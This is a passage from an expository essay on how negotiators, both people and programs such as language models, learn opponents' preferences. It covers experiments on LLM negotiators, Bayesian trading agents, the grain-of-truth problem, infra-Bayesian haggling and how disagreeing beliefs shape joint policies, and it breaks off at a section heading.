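Larrick and Wu attribute this to what they call asymmetric disconfirmation. In their example, Joe would pay up to $1,900 for a used car, and the seller would take as little as $1,500. Suppose one buyer in Joe's position believes the seller's limit is $1,300. He offers that, the seller flatly refuses, and he raises his estimate until it is close to $1,500. Another buyer believes the limit is $1,700 and offers that. The seller accepts, and the buyer never learns that he could have paid $200 less.

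The two estimates averaged exactly $1,500 before the negotiations and about $1,600 afterwards, so the buyers think there was $300 to divide when there was $400. This can happen even if no one was biased at the start. Sellers make the same mistake in the other direction, so both sides can leave thinking they pushed the other to its limit.

The second buyer draws the wrong inference from the seller's acceptance at $1,700, which shows only that the seller's limit is no higher than that. A program that recorded the acceptance as an inequality, as in the methods for interpreting single choices, would allow for the possibility that the limit could be much lower. To learn how much lower, it would still have to make a lower offer to this seller or a similar one.

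For this reason, the most accurate estimate does not always earn the most. If a refused offer wastes only a little time, a buyer does better to start with an estimate that is too low than one that is too high by the same amount, because the seller's refusals will correct the low one. Larrick and Wu therefore recommend more ambitious opening offers, though they accept that an extreme offer may put the other side off. This advice would be wrong in the stopping example, where refused offers are gone for good and expecting too much did more harm than expecting too little.

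The bias may also persist over a career, because people who believe they usually win have little reason to examine how they bargain. Wu told the Los Angeles Times that experienced negotiators are not immune to it (*Negotiating a deal?*, 2007). According to the Program on Negotiation's *A Worse Deal than You Think?*, Larrick and Wu suspect that people also overestimate how many of the mutually beneficial trades they have found.

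### When more information fails to raise the joint gain

Information appears less useful in experiments that change what people know than in studies of judgement. In *Beyond Dividing the Pie*, Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler (2023) had people bargain in a laboratory over several issues and their prices. They often traded the efficient set of issues even though they lacked information about individual aspects of the deal.

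When bargainers had more information about each other's valuations and costs, they reached more agreements if the total gain from a deal was small. But in the 2021 version of *Beyond Dividing the Pie*, Bochet and colleagues report that information did not raise efficiency overall, because when the gain was large, people took more risks and disagreed about what was fair. A bargainer who learns that the other side could afford a much better offer may hold out for it, and the other side may disagree about what each deserves.

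Bundling, the freedom to make one price offer for a combination of issues, did matter. In the machine sale, a seller that knows the buyer's priorities can ask for €120,000 in return for delivery in 2 weeks. If the rules forced the parties to settle the price before the delivery date, the seller could not offer fast delivery in exchange for the higher price, and knowing the buyer's priorities would help it much less.

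Wong (2015), in *Knowledge of Opponents' Power in Power-Asymmetric Negotiations*, simulated a job negotiation in which one party had a better alternative than the other. When the stronger party knew its opponent's alternative, it claimed more for itself, but the agreements were less efficient. One plausible reason is that a party that knows how weak its opponent is can get what it wants by pressing its demands, so it has less need to search for trades.

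### Language models that know the other side's priorities

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, ran a controlled test of what language models do with information about priorities. A buyer and a seller negotiated ten terms of a car purchase, including the price, delivery time, down payment, type of car and warranty. Both had additive utilities, with weights drawn at random for each negotiation. In the main experiment, Alibaba's open model Qwen3-235B-A22B played both roles.

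Cosentino and colleagues ran 100 negotiations in each of four conditions, in which only the first party, only the second, both or neither received a summary of the other's preferences. The summary sorted the terms into critical, important and flexible. The researchers scaled each party's utility so that 0 is its reservation value and 1 its ideal deal.

| Who knows the other's priorities | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | Negotiations without a deal |
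| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Holding information did not give either agent a clear advantage. In the third row, the informed seller's utility fell from 0.446 to 0.402, while the buyer's rose from 0.650 to 0.719. The informed buyer gained almost nothing from its own knowledge.

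The averages appear to cover only negotiations that ended in a deal. If a failure counts as 0, the informed seller's average falls further, from about 0.39 to 0.31, and the buyer's gain disappears (0.57 without information, 0.56 with an informed seller). However, the rise in failures may be due to chance. In a second experiment, Cosentino and colleagues repeated the condition in which neither party had information, and 5% of negotiations failed instead of 13%.

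They also repeated the main experiment with DeepSeek-R1, another open model. When only the seller had information, the buyer's utility rose by 0.070 (almost exactly as before), the seller's fell by 0.016, and failures did not increase. Neither fall in the seller's utility is large compared with its statistical uncertainty, so the evidence that information harmed the sellers is weak, but they clearly did not benefit from it with either model.

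#### Accurate beliefs and unpaid concessions

Cosentino and colleagues checked whether the models had failed because they overlooked the information. They used a language model to extract the negotiators' beliefs about the other side from the reasoning they wrote before each move. A belief counted as correct if it named one of the other party's five most important terms and the direction that party preferred. Informed buyers scored above 0.7 by the middle of the negotiation. Their instructions contained the answers, so this score shows that they took in the information but doesn't measure their ability to infer it. Uninformed negotiators scored above chance, so they learned something from the conversation.

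The informed negotiator's instructions also described the other side's critical terms as leverage and advised demanding something in return for conceding on them. But every negotiator, informed or not, was told to treat reaching a deal as important and to consider reasonable offers seriously, which may have encouraged concessions.

The machine sale shows how the same knowledge can help or hurt. Suppose the parties are about to agree on the even split, worth 0.5 to each, when the seller learns that the buyer cares mostly about delivery. There are several things it could do with this information:

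- It could offer 2 weeks at the same price. The buyer's utility rises to 0.85, and its own falls to 0.35.
- It could offer 2 weeks for €120,000, which is worth 0.7 to each party.
- It could hold delivery at 6 weeks and ask for €120,000, which is worth 0.85 to the seller and 0.35 to the buyer. This works only if the buyer's reservation value is low enough and the buyer is willing to accept so uneven a deal.

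The sellers in the car negotiations often did something like the first. Cosentino and colleagues measured this with two numbers for every revised offer. The concession toward the other side is

c = Σ max(0, d_f · Δ_f)

where the sum runs over the terms f that the negotiator mentioned when it reasoned about the other side. Δ_f is the change in its own offer on that term, and d_f is +1 if it believes the other side wants a higher value and −1 if it believes the opposite. The negotiator's own gain is

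g = (1/K) · Σ sign(θ_k) · Δ_k

summed over its K most important terms, where θ_k is its utility weight for term k. If c is positive and g is not, the negotiator has moved toward the other side's wishes without improving the offer on its own priorities. In the negotiations, g was typically close to zero or negative when c was positive. With Qwen, it was lowest for whichever party had information that the other lacked.

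A value near zero is weaker evidence than it seems, because g ignores the size of the weights. In the machine sale, moving from the even split to €120,000 and 2 weeks raises the price by half its range and shortens delivery by half its range. The two changes cancel, so g is 0 with K = 2, but the seller's utility rises by 0.2. The negative values are harder to explain this way, and the final agreements are consistent with them. When the parties preferred different options on terms such as the type of car or the warranty, buyers got the option they wanted in 63 to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave up the type of car or interior they wanted received almost the same price as sellers who didn't, differing by less than $1,000 on average.

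The pattern depends partly on the model. With Qwen, sellers moved toward what they thought the buyer wanted, while buyers tended to resist what they thought the seller wanted. With DeepSeek-R1, both sides accommodated each other. A program that accommodates an informed human opponent would probably do worse than these figures suggest, since the human could use the same kind of information against it.

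#### The opening price

If the negotiators had traded according to their priorities, a seller that put a high weight on price should have obtained a higher price in return for concessions on other issues. Cosentino and colleagues checked this in the 123 negotiations over a sedan. The final price was only weakly related to either party's price weight but strongly related to the first price anyone proposed.

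They interpret this as anchoring, in which the first number mentioned pulls later numbers toward it. They did not assign opening prices at random, so some other feature of the conversation could have influenced both prices. But the pattern is hard to reconcile with a negotiator that calculates which trades its weights justify.

#### Requiring a plan for each trade

To remedy this, Cosentino and colleagues then had both negotiators fill in a template before each offer, naming a term to concede, a term to demand in return, and the resulting package. If the models had only needed a reminder to ask for something in exchange, the template should have helped.

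When both parties were informed, the template raised the failure rate from 13% to 20%. The deals' average distance from the Pareto frontier stayed about the same, at 0.058 compared with 0.053 before. The seller's utility rose slightly, from 0.440 to 0.463, while the buyer's fell from 0.725 to 0.696. Uninformed negotiators did not benefit either, and there was again no clear improvement with DeepSeek-R1.

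In one exchange, for example, the buyer offered a down payment of 15% if the seller would allow $7,000 for the buyer's old car. The seller replied that it would include the accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000. Each proposal was a sensible trade by itself, but the second reversed the increase in the allowance, so the parties made no progress on it. To build on each other's proposals, they would have had to plan several moves ahead and consider how the other side would respond.

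Information helped the models find more efficient deals, even though it didn't give the informed party a larger share. In the negotiations without a template, the average distance to the Pareto frontier was 0.084 when neither party had information and 0.053 when both did. Both models date from 2025, and later ones may use the information better.

### People, language models and Bayesian programs trading chips

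*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes programs that directly used what they learned. In the paper's bargaining game, three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player has a private value for every other colour, drawn at random from $0.10 to $1.00. The players take turns proposing trades, such as five green chips for five blue ones, and each makes three proposals. If both other players want the trade, the game picks one of them at random. A player's surplus is the increase in the value of its chips.

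Qian and colleagues had 216 people play 144 games in groups of three. They then ran games with the same starting conditions for the language models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro and for a Bayesian program written for the game. This program keeps a probability for every combination of values that the other players might have. It assumes that a player accepts any trade that raises the value of its chips, and it proposes the trade with the highest expected gain, which is its own gain multiplied by the probability that someone accepts. After each acceptance or refusal, it discards the combinations that don't fit that response.

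Suppose the only colours are green and blue, and a blue chip is worth $0.90 to the program. If it offers ten green chips for ten blue ones, it gains $4.00 if another player accepts. Each of the two other players would accept if it valued a blue chip at less than $0.50, and the chance that at least one would accept is about 69%. If the program offers only nine green chips for the ten blue ones, its gain rises to $4.50, but the chance of acceptance falls to about 63%. The program makes the second offer because its expected gain is slightly higher ($2.82 against $2.77).

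If both players refuse, the program concludes that blue chips are worth at least $0.45 to each of them. Its best offer then becomes ten green chips for eight blue ones, provided nothing else changes before its next turn. The new estimate directly changes the offer, so there is no intermediate step where the program could fail to use what it learned.

Groups of Bayesian programs achieved 74 to 80% of the highest total surplus that was possible without leaving any player worse off. People and GPT-4o achieved 54 to 69%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved 42 to 45%. In the version with three colours, GPT-4o achieved 62% and people 59%.

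GPT-4o and people traded differently to reach these similar totals. People tended to ask for as many chips as they offered. The language models often offered more than they asked for, in some cases five chips for one, and more of their proposals would have left them with a loss. Other language models usually accepted their proposals, which used up chips early, so players sometimes lacked the chips for a better trade later. Qian and colleagues also tried having the language model generate several proposals and choose among them, but this did not improve results substantially.

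The Bayesian programs succeeded partly for reasons other than learning. They knew the true range from which the values were drawn, and they were right about how their opponents decided because every opponent was a copy of the same program. They also accepted every trade that brought them an immediate gain, which would have raised the group's surplus even if they had learned nothing. Comparing them with a version that never updated its probabilities would separate the effect of this willingness to trade from the effect of learning.

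The figures also don't show how a Bayesian program would fare against a person, because Qian and colleagues never mixed different kinds of player in one group. Even other programs that accepted any profitable trade often refused the program's offers, and people may also refuse a profitable trade that they consider unfair. The program would misinterpret those refusals, because it treats every refusal as evidence of a high valuation. Both language models date from 2024 and are old by current standards. Qian and colleagues also tried the later Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, but these could not reliably propose valid trades.

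### What turns knowledge into gain

A more accurate estimate can help only if the negotiator's choice depends on it. The Bayesian trading program meets this condition because it uses its estimate to calculate every offer. The language models in the car negotiations could describe the other side's priorities correctly and still choose an offer on some other basis. Similarly, Cui and Lin's model hardly changed its behaviour when they replaced its estimates with false ones. In Konishi and colleagues' simulated talks over a sports facility, the method with the lower error led to fewer full agreements than a less accurate one.

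When a negotiator bases its offers directly on its estimate of the other side's preferences, mistakes in the estimate also carry over into the offers, so a confident Bayesian model can do worse than random choice. The estimate therefore has to be right about the comparisons the negotiator actually faces. Accuracy about the other seven deals doesn't help a seller choose between two packages. Even perfect knowledge of the issue weights isn't enough for it to decide whether to make a final demand.

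To benefit from its knowledge, the informed party also has to ask for something in return, and the rules have to let it do so. If an informed seller simply gives the buyer what the buyer wants, the deal may be more efficient, but the buyer gets the benefit. A seller that hopes to win the buyer's next order may still be content with a smaller share, and its utility function should then include the value of that order.

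Before building a better model of the opponent, developers can test whether it would help by giving the program the opponent's true preferences. If its deals don't improve, no method of learning those preferences will help, and developers should instead improve how the program chooses and answers offers.

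## How a mistaken or incomplete model limits what can be gained

In a simulation, developers can give a program the opponent's true preferences, but a negotiator in the real world has to infer them, and it can infer only preferences it already considers possible. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by a likelihood, so a hypothesis with an initial probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence.

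### When the truth is missing from the hypotheses

A learning problem is realizable if the truth is among the hypotheses the learner considers. Otherwise, more evidence can make the learner more confident in a wrong answer.

Suppose the manufacturer in the machine sale makes a single final offer to each of many similar buyers. It can demand €120,000 with delivery in 6 weeks, which is worth 0.85 to it, or offer delivery in 2 weeks at the same price, which is worth 0.7 and which every buyer would accept. A refusal leaves it with 0.4, so the tougher demand has the higher expected value only if more than two thirds of buyers accept it. Half of them would, but the manufacturer considers only two possibilities, that 10% accept or that 70% do, and initially considers them equally likely.

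The manufacturer tries the tougher demand on ten buyers, and five accept. This result is about 69 times as likely if 70% of buyers accept as if 10% do, so the manufacturer is now almost 99% sure that 70% accept. It keeps making the tougher demand and expects to earn 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.715 per buyer. It actually earns 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.625, less than the 0.7 it could have earned from the easier offer. After five of the next ten buyers also accept, it is more than 99.9% sure that the rate is 70%.

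The manufacturer could discover the mistake by comparing its predictions with the results. After 100 buyers, it would expect about 70 acceptances and see about 50. Bayes' rule doesn't include this comparison, because it only ranks the hypotheses against each other. The manufacturer can easily fix the mistake by considering every percentage from 0 to 100, but listing every hypothesis about an opponent that is also learning is much harder.

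### The grain-of-truth problem

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, studied players who repeat the same game forever. Each player has initial beliefs about the others' strategies, updates them by Bayes' rule, and does whatever maximises its expected payoff. If these beliefs are compatible with the strategies the players really use, they eventually predict each other accurately. Their play then approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. (This is a different idea from the Nash bargaining solution.)

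The beliefs are compatible if every player gives the others' actual strategies a positive probability, however small, called the grain of truth. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, retell a simple case that meets this condition. In each round of a Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting always gives a player a higher score in a single round, but both players do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

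Suppose each player believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until either player defects, and will then defect forever. The best response to this belief is a strategy of the same type, in which the player cooperates until just before the round in which the other is likely to stop. Each player's actual strategy is therefore among those the other considers.

The condition is harder to meet when the players reason about each other in more detail. A seller could try to predict a buyer by simulating the buyer's reasoning. If the buyer also simulates the seller, the seller has to simulate a buyer who is simulating a seller, and so on without end. *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, an online essay on learning in repeated games, describes the problem in terms of complexity. If Bob is as complex as Alice, she cannot represent every environment that might contain him, so two equally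 complex agents cannot each contain a full model of the other.

Negotiating programs avoid the endless simulation by using simpler models, such as one in which the opponent follows a fixed concession curve. But a buyer's program that also learns and adapts its offers to the seller's doesn't follow a fixed curve. When two such programs negotiate, each one's model omits the other's adaptation.

### Why rational players may never learn to predict each other

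*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) shows how this problem can make accurate prediction impossible. In its example, two players, A and B, repeatedly show heads or tails. If the coins match, B buys A an ice cream or a milkshake. If they don't, A buys B a Coke or a bag of chips. Neither player knows how much the other values these prizes.

Suppose A predicts that B will show tails. A then shows tails too. If B predicts well, B expects this and shows heads, so A's prediction is wrong. Both can predict well only if at least one of them is about to choose at random.

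A rational player chooses at random only when both options are worth exactly the same to it. If B expects A to show heads with probability 0.127, B will choose at random only if its utilities for the four prizes make heads and tails equal at that probability. B bases its prediction on past moves, and only finitely many histories are possible by any given round, so B has only finitely many possible predictions. If nature draws B's utilities from a continuous range, the chance that they fit one of these predictions exactly is zero, and therefore at least one player predicts badly in every round.

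This argument assumes that the players ignore the future. Foster and Young also prove a theorem for players who plan ahead. It covers two-player games of pure conflict in which every equilibrium requires the players to randomise over all their actions and each player is slightly uncertain about the other's payoffs. Whatever learning rule the players use, with probability one at least one of them never learns to predict the other. An outside observer might still see a pattern, because the overall frequency of heads can settle down even if neither player ever predicts the next move well.

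Most negotiations are not games of pure conflict. A seller who will refuse anything below €110,000 usually wants the buyer to predict this. Outside games of pure conflict, Foster and Young prove only that learning fails with a probability above zero if the uncertainty about payoffs is normally distributed. Their result is most relevant to the parts of a negotiation where a party loses by being predictable, such as deciding when to give in.

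Miller and Sanchirico (1996) question the relevance of Kalai and Lehrer's result for another reason. The result requires the players to agree from the start on which events are possible, and two strangers may not agree even on that. *Fixed points in mortal population games* also calls this requirement very strict and says that learning fails when players don't meet it.

A negotiator may still do well with a model that is only close to the truth, as long as the other side doesn't react in a way that makes the model wrong. Similarly, someone who considers every possible bias of a coin between 0 and 1 gives the exact true bias a probability of zero, but still learns to predict the coin because nearby values predict it almost as well.

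### A set of strategies large enough for both players

Wyeth and colleagues solve the grain-of-truth problem in theory with a hypothetical device called a reflective oracle. It answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a certain output, even if that program uses the oracle.

This seems to lead to a contradiction, because a program could query the oracle about whether the program itself is more likely to output heads than tails, and then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. A reflective oracle avoids this by answering yes half the time and no half the time. The program then outputs heads with probability one half, which is consistent with both answers.

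Players who share such an oracle can predict each other without endless simulation. Wyeth and colleagues construct a set of strategies that contains every strategy a computer could carry out, as well as the best responses of players who are uncertain which strategy in the set they face. Players who choose from this set can therefore assign a positive probability to each other's strategies. If they know the game and repeat it endlessly, their play comes arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium. This doesn't contradict Foster and Young, whose theorem allows exceptions with a total probability of zero. Wyeth and colleagues consider games whose payoffs a computer can calculate, and there are few enough of these for all of them to be exceptions.

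No real negotiator has a reflective oracle. A program can approximate one more and more closely, but it can never determine how close the approximation is. The players must also share the same oracle, and because many are possible, they need to have coordinated on one before they start learning about each other. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends this line of work to agents that treat themselves as part of the environment they predict, and proves that such agents can predict each other consistently if they have a grain of truth.

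*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that even with a grain of truth, a Bayesian agent may never learn to act optimally if the players also have to learn the rules of the game. According to Wyeth and colleagues, the main obstacle is that an agent may believe exploration is too dangerous, so it never takes the actions that would correct its beliefs. Similarly, the car buyer in Larrick and Wu's example never learned that he had overpaid.

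Wyeth and colleagues avoid this problem with Thompson sampling. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probabilities, and acts for a while as if it were true. The agent therefore sometimes tests hypotheses that it thinks are probably wrong.

### Acting on the most promising hypothesis

*Infra-Bayesian haggling* proposes a method that does not need a full model of the other agent, because a hypothesis needs to describe only part of that agent's behaviour. For example, the hypothesis "The buyer accepts €120,000 and 2 weeks whenever I offer it" can be true of a buyer who is far more complex than the seller. In infra-Bayesian theory, a hypothesis can leave some things open without giving them probabilities, and the agent then plans for the worst case the hypothesis allows.

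The agent starts with a finite set of hypotheses about the others and a probability for each. It then repeats these steps:

1. It discards every hypothesis that its observations have refuted.
2. It finds the remaining hypotheses that promise the highest payoff. If there are several, it picks one at random according to their probabilities.
3. It does what would be best if that hypothesis were true, until an observation refutes it.

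The set always includes the hypothesis that anything can happen. No observation can refute this, so the agent never runs out of hypotheses.

Suppose the manufacturer negotiates with the same buyer every month over another machine, and the buyer accepts any deal worth at least 0.4 to it. The manufacturer has four hypotheses: that the buyer always accepts €120,000 and 6 weeks (worth 0.85 to the manufacturer), that it always accepts €120,000 and 2 weeks (0.7), that it always accepts the even split (0.5), and that anything can happen. Under the last hypothesis, the manufacturer can always get 0.4 by taking another customer's order.

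The manufacturer first demands €120,000 and 6 weeks. This offer is worth only 0.35 to the buyer, whose refusal refutes the first hypothesis. The manufacturer then offers €120,000 and 2 weeks. The buyer accepts, and the manufacturer earns 0.7 every month from then on.

If the manufacturer had never considered that the buyer might pay the full price for fast delivery, it would have offered the even split from the start. The buyer would accept every month, so nothing would refute the hypothesis behind the offer. The manufacturer would earn 0.5 a month without noticing that it could have had 0.7.

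### The guarantee and its limit

The value of a hypothesis is the payoff the agent can be sure of if the hypothesis is true and the agent plays as well as possible:

V(h) = max over the agent's plans, min over the behaviour that h allows, of the agent's average payoff

*Infra-Bayesian haggling* proves that if the agent's set of hypotheses contains a true hypothesis h, the agent's long-run payoff is at least V(h). The result holds in the limit where the agent is so patient that it values the next round hardly more than one in the distant future.

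Observations never refute a true hypothesis, so the agent never has to act on a hypothesis that predicts a lower payoff than the true one. When it acts on a false hypothesis, it either keeps getting roughly the predicted payoff or finds out that the hypothesis is wrong. It can be wrong only a finite number of times, so these mistakes hardly affect its average payoff over an endless series of rounds.

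The guarantee equals the highest value that any true hypothesis in the agent's set supports. In the machine sale, the guarantee is 0.7 if the manufacturer considers trading price for delivery and 0.5 if it doesn't. Adding more true hypotheses about the buyer would not raise the guarantee above 0.7 unless one of them supported a higher value.

The method can still do better than the guarantee, because a false hypothesis may happen to lead to good results. If the buyer kept accepting €120,000 and 6 weeks for many years, but for reasons the manufacturer misunderstood, the manufacturer would get 0.85 throughout, though without any guarantee of this in advance.

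### Two agents haggling in the Prisoner's Dilemma

The guarantee doesn't cover the case where both sides use the method. In the essay's Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent gets 3 if it defects while the other cooperates, 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, and 0 if it cooperates while the other defects.

Both agents start with the simple and attractive hypothesis that the other will cooperate whatever they do. Each therefore defects to get a payoff of 3, sees the other defect, and discards the hypothesis. They then try slightly less ambitious hypotheses, such as that the other will let them defect in most rounds. As long as their demands are incompatible, at least one agent soon has to give up its hypothesis, so the demands fall until they are compatible.

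Where they stop depends on how many ambitious hypotheses each agent has to work through. The table shows the essay's predictions for agent 1.

| Agent 1's ambitious hypotheses | Expected pattern | Payoff per round, agent 1 and agent 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About as many as agent 2 has | Both cooperate | 2 and 2 |
| Slightly fewer | Agent 1 cooperates, agent 2 sometimes defects | Below 2 and above 2 |
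| Far fewer | Usually both defect | 1 and 1, or possibly 1 and 2.5 |

An agent with many ambitious hypotheses lowers its demands slowly, much like a Boulware bargainer, and tends to get more. This advantage doesn't come from accuracy, since most of these hypotheses are false. A more realistic agent would discard them at once and could end up with a worse deal.

To reach steady cooperation, the agents also have to start cooperating at the same time. For this, the essay relies on what it calls password hypotheses. Each predicts that once an agent has made a particular sequence of moves, the password, the other agent will cooperate for as long as the first one does. If both agents happen to finish their passwords in the same round, both start to cooperate and each sees what its hypothesis predicted, even though neither was waiting for the other's password.

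Only the guarantee has a proof. The essay gives informal reasons to expect two similar agents to end up cooperating. It also conjectures that in two-player games, either the agents come close to the Pareto frontier or one of them gets no more than it could secure against a hostile opponent. In a review published with the essay, the researcher who had the original idea calls the argument "pretty informal" and says there isn't even a rigorous conjecture yet.

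According to the essay, the method may not always find an efficient deal when there are three agents. In its example, Alice, Bob and Charlie each demand 1, 2 or 3. They get what they ask for if the demands are (3, 3, 1) or (1, 1, 3). If Alice and Bob both demand 2, they get 2 and Charlie gets nothing. With any other demands, nobody gets anything. All three start by demanding 3 and get nothing. If they lower their demands at the same rate, Alice and Bob reach 2 together and stop there. The three agents then earn 2, 2 and 0, although 3, 3 and 1 would have been better for everyone.

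### How well the method suits real negotiations

The proof assumes that the agent can always recover from a failed attempt. An opponent that punishes a single defection by defecting forever breaks this assumption, because the agent's first move ruins its chance of cooperation. A supplier who breaks off contact after an insulting offer is similar. According to the essay, a weaker assumption would be enough, but an agent that opens with its highest demand will always be vulnerable to opponents who never forgive.

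The method also requires a clear refutation. If the buyer accepts a particular deal four times out of five, its first refusal refutes the hypothesis that it always accepts, and the manufacturer stops making a profitable offer. The essay leaves probabilistic hypotheses for later work, since the agent would need a statistical test to decide when to discard one.

A third difficulty is limited time. A failed attempt does little harm in an endless series of rounds, but two people negotiating over one machine may exchange only ten offers. A buyer who uses eight of them on hopeless demands has little time left to make a good one.

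Even so, a negotiator has good reason to try ambitious hypotheses first. Larrick and Wu found that negotiators who demand too much are corrected when the other side refuses, while those who demand too little get no such correction. Starting with ambitious hypotheses therefore helps if a refusal does little harm, because the negotiator's mistakes will tend to be ones that a refusal can correct.

### When several models fit all the data

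A negotiator may never identify the correct model, even if that model is among its hypotheses. Models are unidentifiable if they predict the same observations, because no amount of such data can separate them. For example, Restificar and Haddawy's seller could not distinguish a cautious buyer who expected the seller to give in from a risk-seeking buyer who expected the talks to collapse.

*Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* (Clifton, 2021) shows how the problem can prevent a deal. In the ultimatum game, a Proposer offers a Responder a share s of a sum of money. If the Responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed; otherwise, neither gets anything. A Responder who cared only about the money would accept any positive offer, but people often refuse offers they consider unfair.

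Clifton considers two explanations. The Responder may dislike being treated unfairly, or it may want a reputation for refusing low offers so that it gets better ones in future. In the model, an offer is unfair if it is below 0.4, and the Responder's utilities for such an offer are

U(accept) = s − F

U(refuse) = I

The Responder accepts a share s if s is greater than F + I, where F is how much it dislikes accepting an unfair share and I is how much it expects to gain later by refusing. By watching many games, an observer can find out that F + I is 0.2, but not how much F and I each contribute.

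| | Fairness matters more | Reputation matters more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| F | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| I | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Smallest share accepted when reputation counts | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Smallest share accepted in a one-off game | 0.15 | 0.05 |

Each past decision is equally likely under both models, so a Proposer that starts out 90% sure that reputation matters more will still be 90% sure after a million games.

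Now the Proposer has to make an offer in a game that both players know is one-off. The Responder has no reason to protect its reputation, so only F matters. An offer just above 0.15 is certain to succeed and leaves the Proposer with about 0.85. An offer just above 0.05 would leave it with about 0.95, but succeeds only if the reputation model is right. The Proposer therefore expects about 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 from the lower offer, slightly more than 0.85, so it makes that offer. In Clifton's example, F is really 0.15, so the Responder refuses and both get nothing.

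The same thing could happen in the machine sale. A buyer may have spent years refusing €120,000 and 6 weeks because it has a good alternative, or because it wants to be known as a tough customer. If it is about to buy its last machine, its reputation no longer matters. The seller could not tell from the past refusals whether the buyer will now accept.

### How serious the ultimatum example is

Clifton admits to biasing the example by choosing a prior that strongly favours the wrong model. The Proposer makes the lower offer only if it gives the reputation model a probability above 0.85 / 0.95, or about 89.5%. If it gave the two models equal probability, it would expect 0.475 from the lower offer, so it would offer 0.15 instead.

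A prior of 90% might also be correct. If reputation does matter more to nine Responders out of ten, the lower offer is a reasonable gamble that fails one time in ten. The Proposer has made an error only if it had no good basis for the 90%, and it cannot determine from the games it has watched whether it had one.

A Proposer that doubts its prior has a good reason to offer 0.15 rather than 0.05, since the lower offer raises its expected payoff by only 0.005. Offering 0.15 gives away 0.10 if reputation turns out to matter more, while offering 0.05 loses 0.85 if fairness does. In other negotiations, the safe offer can require a larger sacrifice. In the machine sale, the seller must offer 2 weeks instead of 6 to be sure of a deal, which lowers its payoff by 0.15.

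Observing the Responder in an anonymous one-off game could also distinguish the models, because it could not build a reputation there. It would accept an offer of 0.10 if it normally cared more about reputation, and refuse if it cared more about fairness. Researchers make ultimatum experiments anonymous for this reason. Outside the laboratory, a negotiator would find it much harder to convince a counterpart that no one will remember its refusal.

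The Proposer cannot solve the problem by making several offers to the same Responder. If the Responder expects more offers, it again has something to gain from a reputation, and the smallest share it accepts goes back up to 0.20. The Proposer would then learn only the sum of F and I, which it already knew.

Clifton argues that the problem is especially severe between strategic agents. Each may have to model the other's model of itself, so many more explanations fit the same behaviour. An agent may also behave in ways that hide what it wants.

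Clifton suggests choosing the initial probabilities carefully and making sure that agents can take into account all the models that fit the data. The second suggestion would protect a negotiator that picks the most probable model and ignores the rest. It would not have helped the Proposer in the example, which already considered both models and still made the wrong offer because of its initial probabilities.

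### When the parties hold different models

Two negotiators may each have a reasonable model and still disagree about what will happen. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) studies how such disagreement affects a joint decision. In its setting, two players with different beliefs and utility functions build a machine to act for both. They might be two countries sharing a powerful AI system or a couple with a household robot. Before the machine starts, they agree on its policy, which specifies what it will do after every possible series of observations.

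A policy is Pareto-optimal if it lies on the Pareto frontier when each player calculates its expected utility from its own beliefs. It might seem natural to give each player's utility a fixed weight, but Critch proves that a Pareto-optimal policy has to change the weights when the players' predictions differ. At each step, the machine maximises

w₁·P₁(o)·E₁[U₁] + w₂·P₂(o)·E₂[U₂]

Here w₁ and w₂ are the initial weights. P₁(o) is the probability player 1 assigned to everything the machine has observed so far, given what the machine did. E₁[U₁] is the utility player 1 now expects. The terms for player 2 are defined the same way.

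Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and three events occur. Alice had given each event a probability of 0.9, and Bob had given each 0.5. Alice's weight is now proportional to 0.9³ = 0.729 and Bob's to 0.5³ = 0.125. Dividing by the total gives Alice a weight of about 85% and Bob about 15%. The machine still gives Bob's wishes some weight, but when they conflict with Alice's, it usually does what Alice wants.

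#### Why both players would agree to this

Critch illustrates the result with a robot that has to divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green.

If the robot always cuts the cake in half, Alice and Bob each get 20. If it instead gives Alice the whole cake when the cake looks red, and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this second policy, which amounts to a bet on the colour.

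A robot with fixed equal weights could not carry out the bet, because it would split the cake whatever colour it saw. Half a cake each gives a weighted total of 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 20 = 20, while a whole cake for one player gives only 0.5 × 30 = 15. If the weights can shift, and Alice has 90% of the weight after the robot sees red, giving her the whole cake yields a total of 27, while splitting it still yields 20.

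Critch proves the general result by imagining a hidden coin toss that decides both whose beliefs are true and whose utility counts. The initial weights are the probabilities of the coin's two sides. The best policy for this imaginary world is also Pareto-optimal for the real players. In that world, the machine would use its observations to update the probability that the coin favours Alice by Bayes' rule, so the weights change in the same way.

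Ordinary contracts can contain similar bets. Suppose the seller in the machine sale thinks the machine has a 10% chance of breaking down in the first year, and the buyer thinks the chance is 50%. They could agree that the buyer pays €3,000 more for the machine, and the seller pays the buyer €10,000 if it breaks down. The seller expects to gain 3,000 − 1,000 = €2,000, and the buyer expects to gain 5,000 − 3,000 = €2,000. If the seller is right, the buyer instead loses €2,000 on average.

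#### Why the bet may be a bad idea

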